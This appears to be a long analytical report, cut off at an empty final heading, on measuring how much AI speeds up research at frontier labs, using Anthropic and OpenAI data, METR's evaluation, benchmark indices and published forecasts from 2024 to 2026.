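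The same share is therefore consistent with a researcher uplift of about 1, 1.35 or 3.3. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be 1.0, 1.2 or 1.9 times as fast. These figures leave out the speedup on level 3 work. If AI did 26% of the old work in no time, doubled the speed of another 64%, and did not affect the last 10%, the work would take 0 + 32 + 10 = 42% as long as before, an uplift of 2.4. Most of the time saved would come from the 64%, which the headline share does not count.

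To settle which case applies, Anthropic would have to publish how long people now spend on each category of work, roughly how long the same work took before, and which categories barely existed without AI.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI measured whether its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", an AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful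 tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, published in November, estimated how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

How much a higher success rate helps depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, so the agent barely helps. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, which makes her 1.4 times as fast as working by hand. If instructing and checking take a full hour, she is slower with the agent at 23% and only 1.15 times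 as fast at 46%.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's post gives the rates for monitoring and launching training runs and for inference code (the software that runs finished models), and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the other two. The last column uses the same assumptions as above, with half an hour for instructing and checking.

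| Task | Success rate | Speedup on a three-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.7 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.2 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.2 |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | 1.1 |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 1.1 |

Success rates differ less between broader groups of tasks. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

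These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warned, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose that from March to October, agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks. If researchers delegated only inference code in March, and monitoring made up 39% of their requests by October, the average success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% even though the agents had not improved. This case is extreme, but grouping tasks by length does not rule it out. People may also give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it, in which case the success rate understates how much the agent has improved.

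OpenAI also reported how much researchers use agents, which is easier to count. In mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 such days per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. The two measures have different denominators, but if people work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. All of these totals measure an input to research, not its results, because an agent that repeats a failed approach all night adds to them.

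### What researchers would give up

In OpenAI's November survey, 101 researchers said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

These answers can give a rough multiplier. Suppose research speed depends on labour and compute as in Greenblatt's formula, and the agents multiply a team's labour by *U*. If a team would give up at most 40% of its people to keep the agents, it is as productive with the agents and 60% of its labour as with all of its labour and no agents. Then 0.6 × *U* = 1, so *U* is 1.67. With an exponent on labour of 0.55, the agents make research 1.32 times as fast. If the team would instead give up at most 30% of its compute, the multiplier is smaller, because the agents only have to make research 1 ÷ 0.7^0.45 = 1.17 times as fast to make up for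 the lost compute.

The two answers agree if the exponent on labour is about 0.41 instead of 0.55, and both then imply a speedup of 1.23. This exponent lies between Greenblatt's estimate and the 0.33 that Ho and Whitfill derived from spending. The calculation has an advantage over asking people how much faster they are, because they compare AI with things they can imagine losing.

The 1.67 estimate is still based on hypothetical questions. Losing 40% of a team probably slows it by less than 40%, because the remaining people have less coordinating to do. If so, 1.67 is too high. On the other hand, the question concerned frontier coding agents, so respondents may have assumed they would keep older AI tools, in which case the speedup over having no AI would be larger. Three months is also short enough that a team might get by with fewer chips by finishing work it had already started.

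Another poll suggests a higher value. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. If every researcher's agents were worth one extra colleague, a team should be willing to give up half of its people, somewhat more than the 40% in the larger survey. But the questions differ, and the two answers may not conflict, because an engineer who has just joined a project is less valuable than a colleague who already knows it.

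Researchers also told OpenAI where the main ideas behind recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

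This fits OpenAI's September finding that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. A word count would miss the importance of planning, though, because a decision takes few words. In line with Amdahl's law, OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

### Tests with a fixed goal

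Records of daily work are hard to compare over time because people give AI different tasks as time passes. A test with a fixed task avoids this problem. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

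The test shows that Claude became better at this kind of optimisation, and neither a judge's opinion nor a change in the mix of tasks can explain the gain. But the factor of 52 is the speedup of one program, not of research. Converting it into hours of labour saved would require knowing how long a person would take to reach a 52-fold speedup, and Anthropic gave a human time only for a 4-fold one. The starting code also leaves a lot of room for improvement if someone can quadruple its speed in a day, whereas most of the easy improvements to a laboratory's main training code have presumably been made already.

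In July 2026 METR proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that deals with both problems. It is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents typically make quick progress at first and then run out of ideas, so they do better than people on budgets below the horizon and worse on budgets above it. The budget covers computing power for experiments plus either wages or the cost of running the agent.

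METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. By March 2026 contestants had cut the training time to about 86 seconds. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then had agents start from the March record in six runs that cost more than $10,000 in total.

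The resulting horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which at the human rate buys an improvement of about 1.2%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of them. METR concluded that autonomous optimisation was not having a dramatic effect on progress in NanoGPT.

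One gain is a factor of 52 and the other about 1% largely because the starting points differ. On Anthropic's code, a person can make a fourfold gain in less than a day, while on NanoGPT two days of work bring 1%. The NanoGPT task is probably closer to improving a frontier training recipe, although NanoGPT is far smaller than any commercial model. Because the expenditure horizon is in dollars, forecasters can compare it with what a laboratory spends on research. A horizon of $3,000 would have to grow by several orders of magnitude before agents could replace the work that a team's yearly budget pays for on a single problem.

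The measure covers only agents working alone. A person who uses an agent for the parts it does well may outperform both the agent alone and a person alone, and most researchers currently use AI this way. To measure that combination, METR would need an experiment comparing work done with and without AI, and such experiments have become hard to run. The horizon also applies only to problems with a single numerical goal, and it will be too low if other agents have already found the improvements that agents find easily. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the horizon will no longer exist, and METR suggested that by many definitions AI research would then be automated.

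Neither test covers the choice of what to work on. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that knew how each session had ended judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in late 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people went wrong, a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models does suggest that AI is also getting better at the kind of work where people still lead. However, a judgement about the next hour of a session is much easier to test than one about the next year of research.

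### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed fourteen metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and people's ability to oversee the research. It argued that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so companies should collect several with different weaknesses. Some of the metrics would give forecasters numbers they currently have to guess.

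One measure is the capital share of research spending, the fraction spent on computing power and other equipment rather than staff. Ho and Whitfill had to guess this fraction to estimate how much labour matters. If a company published it every year, readers could also see whether it was changing. If spending shares match each input's contribution, a rise in the capital share from 60% to 80% would lower the exponent on labour from 0.4 to 0.2, and a researcher uplift of 4 would speed up research 1.3 times instead of 1.7. But if the additional money paid for running agents, it bought labour in another form, and the exponent on labour might not have fallen at all.

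The distribution of compute, another proposed metric, would help tell these cases apart. A company could report how much of its compute goes to experiments, to training its next model and to agents that do research. Chan and colleagues considered compute distribution, the capital share and the number of researchers relatively easy to collect. The number of researchers matters because a laboratory that has doubled its research staff would probably have sped up even without better AI.

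Records of how researchers spend their time take more effort to collect, but would improve estimates of researcher uplift the most. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output depends heavily on his assumption that researchers used to spend half of their time coding. Time records from before and after the spread of agents would replace that assumption and help measure the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily extra code makes up for other work. If researchers still spent half of their time coding after coding became much faster, the elasticity would be near 1. A sharp fall in coding's share would suggest a lower elasticity.

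Companies have few records of how their staff spent their time before coding agents, and they cannot collect them now. They could still start recording today and track the changes as newer models arrive. Chan and colleagues suggested that other organisations develop time-tracking software for this, and that governments set up confidential reporting for figures companies would not want rivals to see, such as how they divide their compute. Toner and colleagues found that the public evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

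## Measured acceleration and how much of it is due to AI

Surveys, automation levels and success rates all measure how a laboratory does its research. Forecasters can instead start from the results. They compare the current rate of improvement in the laboratory's models with the rate in an earlier period, which gives the historical acceleration, and then estimate how much of that acceleration AI caused. This last step is needed to get a progress multiplier, and it is by far the hardest.

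This approach doesn't require anyone to imagine a month without AI. It also covers the whole organisation, including delays when reviewers cannot keep up and work by agents that no employee would count as their own. But it doesn't show why scores rise faster, since hiring many more people or finding a new training method can have the same effect as using a large number of coding agents.

### A common scale for models

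A single benchmark is little use for measuring progress over several years, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it and then have no room to improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics alone, which illustrates the method. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

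1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply success on the question depends on ability. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model one unit worse has 27%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of all the models on all the questions. Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale, as long as other models took both. Epoch AI stretched its mathematics scale to line up with the ECI, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

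Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. Suppose the index used to gain 15 points a year, an illustrative figure from Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, not Anthropic's actual rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, so 15 points correspond to about a tenfold increase. If the index gains 28.5 points a year instead, effective compute grows about 80-fold. Nearly doubling the index's yearly gain therefore makes the yearly growth factor about eight times as large.

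### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR applied this approach to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress comes from adding compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast to produce one. After seeing the evidence, most of the team changed their minds.

Anthropic gave METR far more data than any outsider had seen before. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, it included scores for internal models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in many areas, headcount, and records crediting specific advances to specific staff. METR also saw how much the company spent on running AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few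 cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

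Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts the interval does not cover, such as whether the index measures the right abilities. Team members still disagreed, and METR was less certain how far the acceleration extended to broader, vaguer tasks.

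Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and METR's findings did depend on it. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster.

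### A jump or a steeper slope

The estimate rose quickly in the weeks before METR published. Anthropic's documentation gave a speedup of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because, as Infobae reported, it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

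Thezvi noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Suppose the index normally gains 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 13.5. The company gains 28.5 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, but only 15 the year after. If the yearly rate has changed, it gains 28.5 points again. The internal models suggest that the rate has changed, because they kept improving quickly after the jump, but three models over about four months are a small sample.

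Dates can distort the slope too. If analysts dated older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, and release usually came three months later, a year of ordinary progress would seem to take nine months, an apparent acceleration of 1.33. The choice of October 2025 as the turning point also matters, because picking the date after seeing the scores tends to produce a sharper bend than fixing it beforehand. Thomas noted that METR's estimate varied across choices of method by more than the confidence interval suggests.

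### Why training compute is not the explanation

METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its detailed evidence is not public, but a rough calculation shows how much faster compute would have had to grow. If compute and software each used to supply half of the 15 points a year, compute's contribution would have had to rise from 7.5 points to 21, a 2.8-fold increase, to bring the total to 28.5 on its own. If Anthropic's training compute used to triple every year, it would have had to grow about 22-fold a year instead. METR had the company's training compute figures and would easily have noticed growth on that scale.

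However, METR's conclusion was about training compute, and other inputs may have contributed. A laboratory can speed up software progress by buying more chips for experiments or hiring more researchers. Anthropic's total staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Some of the gains may also have come from ideas that people had without much help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* pointed out that Anthropic itself attributed the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities to human efforts, without giving details.

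A laboratory can also move compute from one kind of training to another. If it spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount tenfold with little change in the total. Progress may then speed up for a while even though total compute stays on trend, but the speedup ends once reinforcement learning takes a large share. METR had figures for separate kinds of training, so it could look for such a shift.

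METR listed influences other than AI as one of the main reasons it might have overestimated the significance of the acceleration. It believed these influences had played a large role in late 2025, but by October 2026 it thought AI was the main cause.

### Eighty per cent of what?

Infobae reported that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. METR's reasons are not public because Anthropic redacted them, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The published evidence on AI's share is mostly interviews and surveys, which METR found hard to interpret. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

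The figure of 80% can also be read in two ways. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the excess is 0.9. Removing 80% of the excess leaves 1 + 0.18 = 1.18, so AI makes progress 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast. Alternatively, the 1.9 can be treated as the product of two factors, one from AI and one from everything else, with AI's factor making up 80% of the total on a logarithmic scale. AI then makes progress 1.9^0.8 = 1.7 times as fast. The table applies both readings to METR's range.

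| Measured acceleration | AI's factor if it caused 80% of the excess | AI's factor if it caused 80% on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.41 |

The ambiguity matters less than the uncertainty about the acceleration itself or the share of it that AI caused. If AI caused only half of the excess in the middle row, its factor would be 1.9 ÷ 1.45 = 1.3.

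These factors measure the speedup in all AI progress, while the progress multiplier covers only software. If software would account for half of progress without AI's help, a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 implies a progress multiplier of about 2.2 or 2.3. If software would account for two thirds, the multiplier is about 1.9 or 2.0.

Another difficulty is that the 1.9 covers a whole year, while the 80% is AI's share of the excess at the end of it. Suppose AI caused 40% of the excess in the first six months and 80% in the next six, an average of 60%. Then the year's figure would have been 1.36 without AI, so AI made progress only 1.9 ÷ 1.36 = 1.4 times as fast. If progress was faster than 1.9 in the last few months, the current factor could be higher than the table shows.

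Stating AI's contribution as a percentage of the speedup also assumes that progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. If research had become harder and the pace without AI had fallen to 0.8 times its earlier level, AI would have made progress 1.9 ÷ 0.8 = 2.4 times as fast. Its share of the increase would then be 1.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 120%. A share of 80% therefore implies that hiring, compute and new methods more than made up for the growing difficulty of research, which outsiders cannot check.

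### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to estimate researcher uplift. Software is only one source of progress, so she estimated that software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widened this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Under that assumption, researchers must speed up by the square of the gain in software progress, which gives an uplift of about 4 to 9.

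Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner while hiring still grows at its old rate, so AI must help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. By October it had been doing so for several months. Cotra called the result very uncertain. She thought it was surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls, but those polls are too weak to confirm it.

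The growth equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* shows roughly how much this step matters. Suppose software efficiency normally triples in a year but grows 27-fold in the accelerated year, all because of AI. It ends the year nine times higher than it would have been. With β = 1, research is then nine times as hard, so keeping growth at three times its normal rate requires labour to contribute 27 times as much as usual. With λ = 1.4, that takes about 10 times as much labour. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, which give the same *r*, it takes about 23 times as much. Cotra's 10 is therefore a reasonable central guess, but even a perfect measurement of the doubling would not determine the uplift.

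The calculation overstates the uplift if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. With a factor of 1.6 for AI and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, the uplift is only 3 to 4, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is still far more than the 1.55 Greenblatt guessed for Mythos Preview.

Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its safety threshold for a dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

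### Causes that add up to more than 100%

The acceleration can't be divided into separate shares for AI and other causes, because the effects of labour and compute multiply. Suppose AI triples researchers' speed while the company also triples its experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, research goes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast. Without AI it would go 1.64 times as fast, so AI accounts for 1.36 of the gain of 2, or 68%. Without the extra compute it would go 1.83 times as fast, so the compute accounts for 1.17, or 59%. The shares add up to 127% because part of the gain needs both and is counted twice.

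Taking logarithms gives shares of 55% and 45%, which add up to 100% only because the joint gain is split according to a convention. The progress multiplier, which is 3 ÷ 1.64 = 1.83 in this case, needs no such convention. If evaluators reported an estimated pace without AI instead of a percentage, readers would not have to guess which convention was used.

An improvement found in the spring may first show up in a model that finishes training in the autumn, which makes it hard to match causes with effects. If the delay is six months, scores from October 2025 reflect research from about April 2025, when METR's trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It also means that scores don't yet reflect the most recent help from AI, so estimates based on them can be too low when AI is improving quickly.

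AI revenue also makes it harder to tell how much of an acceleration is due to AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Companies can spend this money on chips, and if the chips speed up research, better AI has in a sense caused the acceleration. Someone forecasting a takeoff should count that gain, but it does not belong in the progress multiplier because AI did none of the research. Anyone comparing a measured acceleration with a multiplier has to decide whether to include the acceleration funded by AI revenue.

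The AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the kind laboratories train for, and METR warned that it might exaggerate the improvement for this reason. Suppose half of the abilities that matter are easy to check and are improving twice as fast as before, while the other half are still on their old trend. The index would then rise twice as fast as before, but overall ability would improve only 1.5 times as fast. But METR also found signs that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the error could go in either direction.

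### The acceleration of 2024

The ECI had sped up once before, in a period when AI could do little research. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on several measures of progress, fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later scores. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best fit was two straight lines, with the line for reasoning models higher and steeper. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

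*METR Time Horizons* described a similar change. The length of task that AI could complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The paper attributed the acceleration to the growth of reinforcement learning and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending.

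A new training method can produce a doubling on an index, so a doubling does not by itself indicate automated research. METR bases its case for AI's role on what it saw inside the company, and the size of the acceleration adds little to that case.

The change in 2024 also affects METR's baseline. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year in the first half of the baseline period and by 20 in the second, after it adopted reasoning training. A current pace of 28.5 would be 1.9 times the average of 15, but only 1.4 times the pace just before October 2025. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. Comparing the present with the fastest earlier period, as Anthropic's policy requires, would reduce this problem, but a shorter baseline has fewer models, which makes the estimate noisier.

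METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next twelve months, and it thought there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in this finding. If much of the current pace comes from reinforcement learning, progress could slow even while AI's help with research keeps growing.

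### Public records of discovery

If AI were greatly speeding up research on algorithms, one might expect public records to be broken faster. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this kind of acceleration in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws. The developers of the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and Cunningham and Rush could confirm that AI had found 18 of these. Mathematics had probably accelerated too. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July. However, not every preprint contains a discovery, and the number of flaws that attackers actually used rose much more slowly than the number reported.

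Cunningham and Rush examined seven long-running records of algorithmic improvement and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no sign of a change. Only one of its updates credits a language model, and that update made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system set a new record by cutting the time about 23%, but the improvement was not outstanding by historical standards. AI's five credited contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun added up to a fairly small share of its progress.

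This is the best public evidence against a large acceleration, but it is weaker than seven separate results would suggest. The record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia has not moved since October 2023, the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication last improved in 2024, and the data for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, end with its 2025 release. None of these three could have shown an acceleration during 2026. NanoGPT contestants have made steady progress since September 2025, after eight months with little improvement, and Cunningham and Rush thought uncredited use of AI might be part of the reason.

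They also suggested explanations for the gap between fields. People may have spent much more on using AI to look for security flaws than on using it to improve chess programs. AI may be worse at some kinds of problem, or laboratories may be keeping their own algorithms secret. Secrecy would reconcile the public records with METR's findings at Anthropic, since the company has a strong incentive to hide improvements to its training methods. Outsiders may also have weaker tools, because Anthropic limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models.

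The gains that laboratories do announce are hard to translate into a speedup. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in Gemini's software 23% faster, reducing the model's training time by 1%. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress. A laboratory would need many such gains to double its pace, and it could be making them without outsiders knowing. The public records therefore give some reason to doubt that AI has sped up algorithmic research everywhere, but they are weak evidence about the pace inside a company that spends heavily on agents and publishes few of its results.

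## Published estimates of the speedup, 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, forecasters, evaluators and Anthropic have estimated how much AI speeds up work at the leading laboratories. Their estimates range from 1.05x to 12x, partly because the models improved a great deal in two years. Much of the remaining spread is because some estimates are for the speed of coding and others for the speed of AI progress as a whole.

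### The late-2024 survey and the 1.05 in *AI 2027*

A survey for *AI 2027* asked four frontier AI researchers how much AI assistance multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress across their whole company, compared with having no AI from after 2022. The reported median was about 1.15. A later list gives five answers, which are 2, 1.3, 1.2, 1.15 and just over 1.05. Most dated from November 2024, and the lowest came from someone who had since left frontier research. The median of that list is 1.2 rather than 1.15, but with so few people the difference means little.

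The authors nevertheless entered 1.05 for December 2024 on the scenario's website, rising to 1.13 in April 2025 and 1.30 by December 2025. When a reader questioned the gap, they gave several reasons. The website allowed AI from 2023 in its baseline, which lowers the multiplier. They also suspected that respondents had confused faster researchers with faster research, because at least two people's other answers suggested they did not distinguish the two. Finally, they gave weight to their own views because they had thought about the question for longer than the respondents.

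If the 1.15 was really a researcher uplift, Greenblatt's formula turns it into a software speedup of 1.15^0.55 = 1.08. Lowering that to 1.05 requires the AI systems of 2023 to account for the other 3%, which is plausible. The correction is therefore defensible, though the authors admitted that they had not followed an exact procedure. They also agreed that repeating the survey in spring 2025 might well give a median of 1.33, although their website had 1.13 at the time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, further lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario.

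### Greenblatt's estimates in 2026

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 by the start of April. He counted designing software, choosing features and meeting colleagues as engineering, along with writing code. He thought overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour and labour is one of several inputs.

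He thought people inside the laboratories might honestly report a much larger speedup. On many individual tasks, AI cut the human time needed by a factor of 3 to 10. People had moved towards such tasks, so if asked how many times longer their current work would take without AI, they might answer anything from 3 to 20. AI-written code was also sloppier, and fewer people understood it, although he thought this mattered less in research, where experiments are often small and self-contained.

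Guessing from outside the companies, Greenblatt expected Anthropic to be gaining more than OpenAI, and OpenAI substantially more than Google DeepMind, whose models he considered much worse at coding. He acknowledged that DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models, which would narrow the gap.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Greenblatt raised his engineering estimate to 1.75 and put researcher uplift at 1.55, in a Redwood Research post that disputed the company's fourfold figure. Todd used a similar figure of 1.6 for labour and concluded that AI progress was about 1.2 times as fast. By August, Greenblatt's private estimate of researcher uplift had reached 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project. That implies a multiplier of about 1.23 for overall progress, within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that thezvi reported Greenblatt had expected for the year.

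### The AI Futures Project's current figures

Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift in August 2026 was 2. He treated the 1.04 from METR's late-2025 trial as a rough lower bound. Anthropic's staff survey suggested 4. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 covered all research labour, so the figure for coding alone was presumably higher.

He expected the gain (the uplift minus 1) to double every five months. In the project's simple model, AI can replace a company's whole coding staff when the uplift reaches about 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

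The five-month doubling time came partly from Anthropic's surveys. In September 2025, a group chosen from the heaviest users of its coding agent reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later survey gave 4 for Mythos Preview. The gain above 1 therefore rose twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures forecasters lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

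The forecasters argued that staff who exaggerate would not distort the trend unless the exaggeration had grown. This holds only if people exaggerate the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the uplift itself by a constant factor of 1.2, the true values would be 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain would have grown 56-fold. The two surveys also sampled different people, so the doubling time is much less reliable than the estimate of 2.

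In the August update, the forecasters also dropped their model's assumption that research was currently moving about as fast as it would without AI, because it was "increasingly false".

### What Anthropic said about each model

Anthropic has published its own assessments in risk reports and in system cards, where it reports its tests of new models. In the April card for Mythos Preview, it judged that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. According to Todd, it also reported that one of 18 researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software.

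Anthropic also argued in the card that a speedup from AI in recent models' progress would be no cause for alarm about Mythos Preview, since the older models that helped build them would be responsible. Greenblatt thought this was backward. If weaker models had already sped up research noticeably, a stronger one should speed it up more. His reply is convincing, since the assessment is meant to show what comes next.

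By August Anthropic was much less sure. In its public risk report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR had a point, because readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

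The cards for the next two models gave lower numbers, at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. These figures do not show that research had slowed, since a minimum of 1.5 is consistent with a best estimate near 2. On 9 November, in the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold for a doubling, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors in its prospectus that the company had met the threshold. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about what Anthropic expects from future ones.

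### The estimates by date

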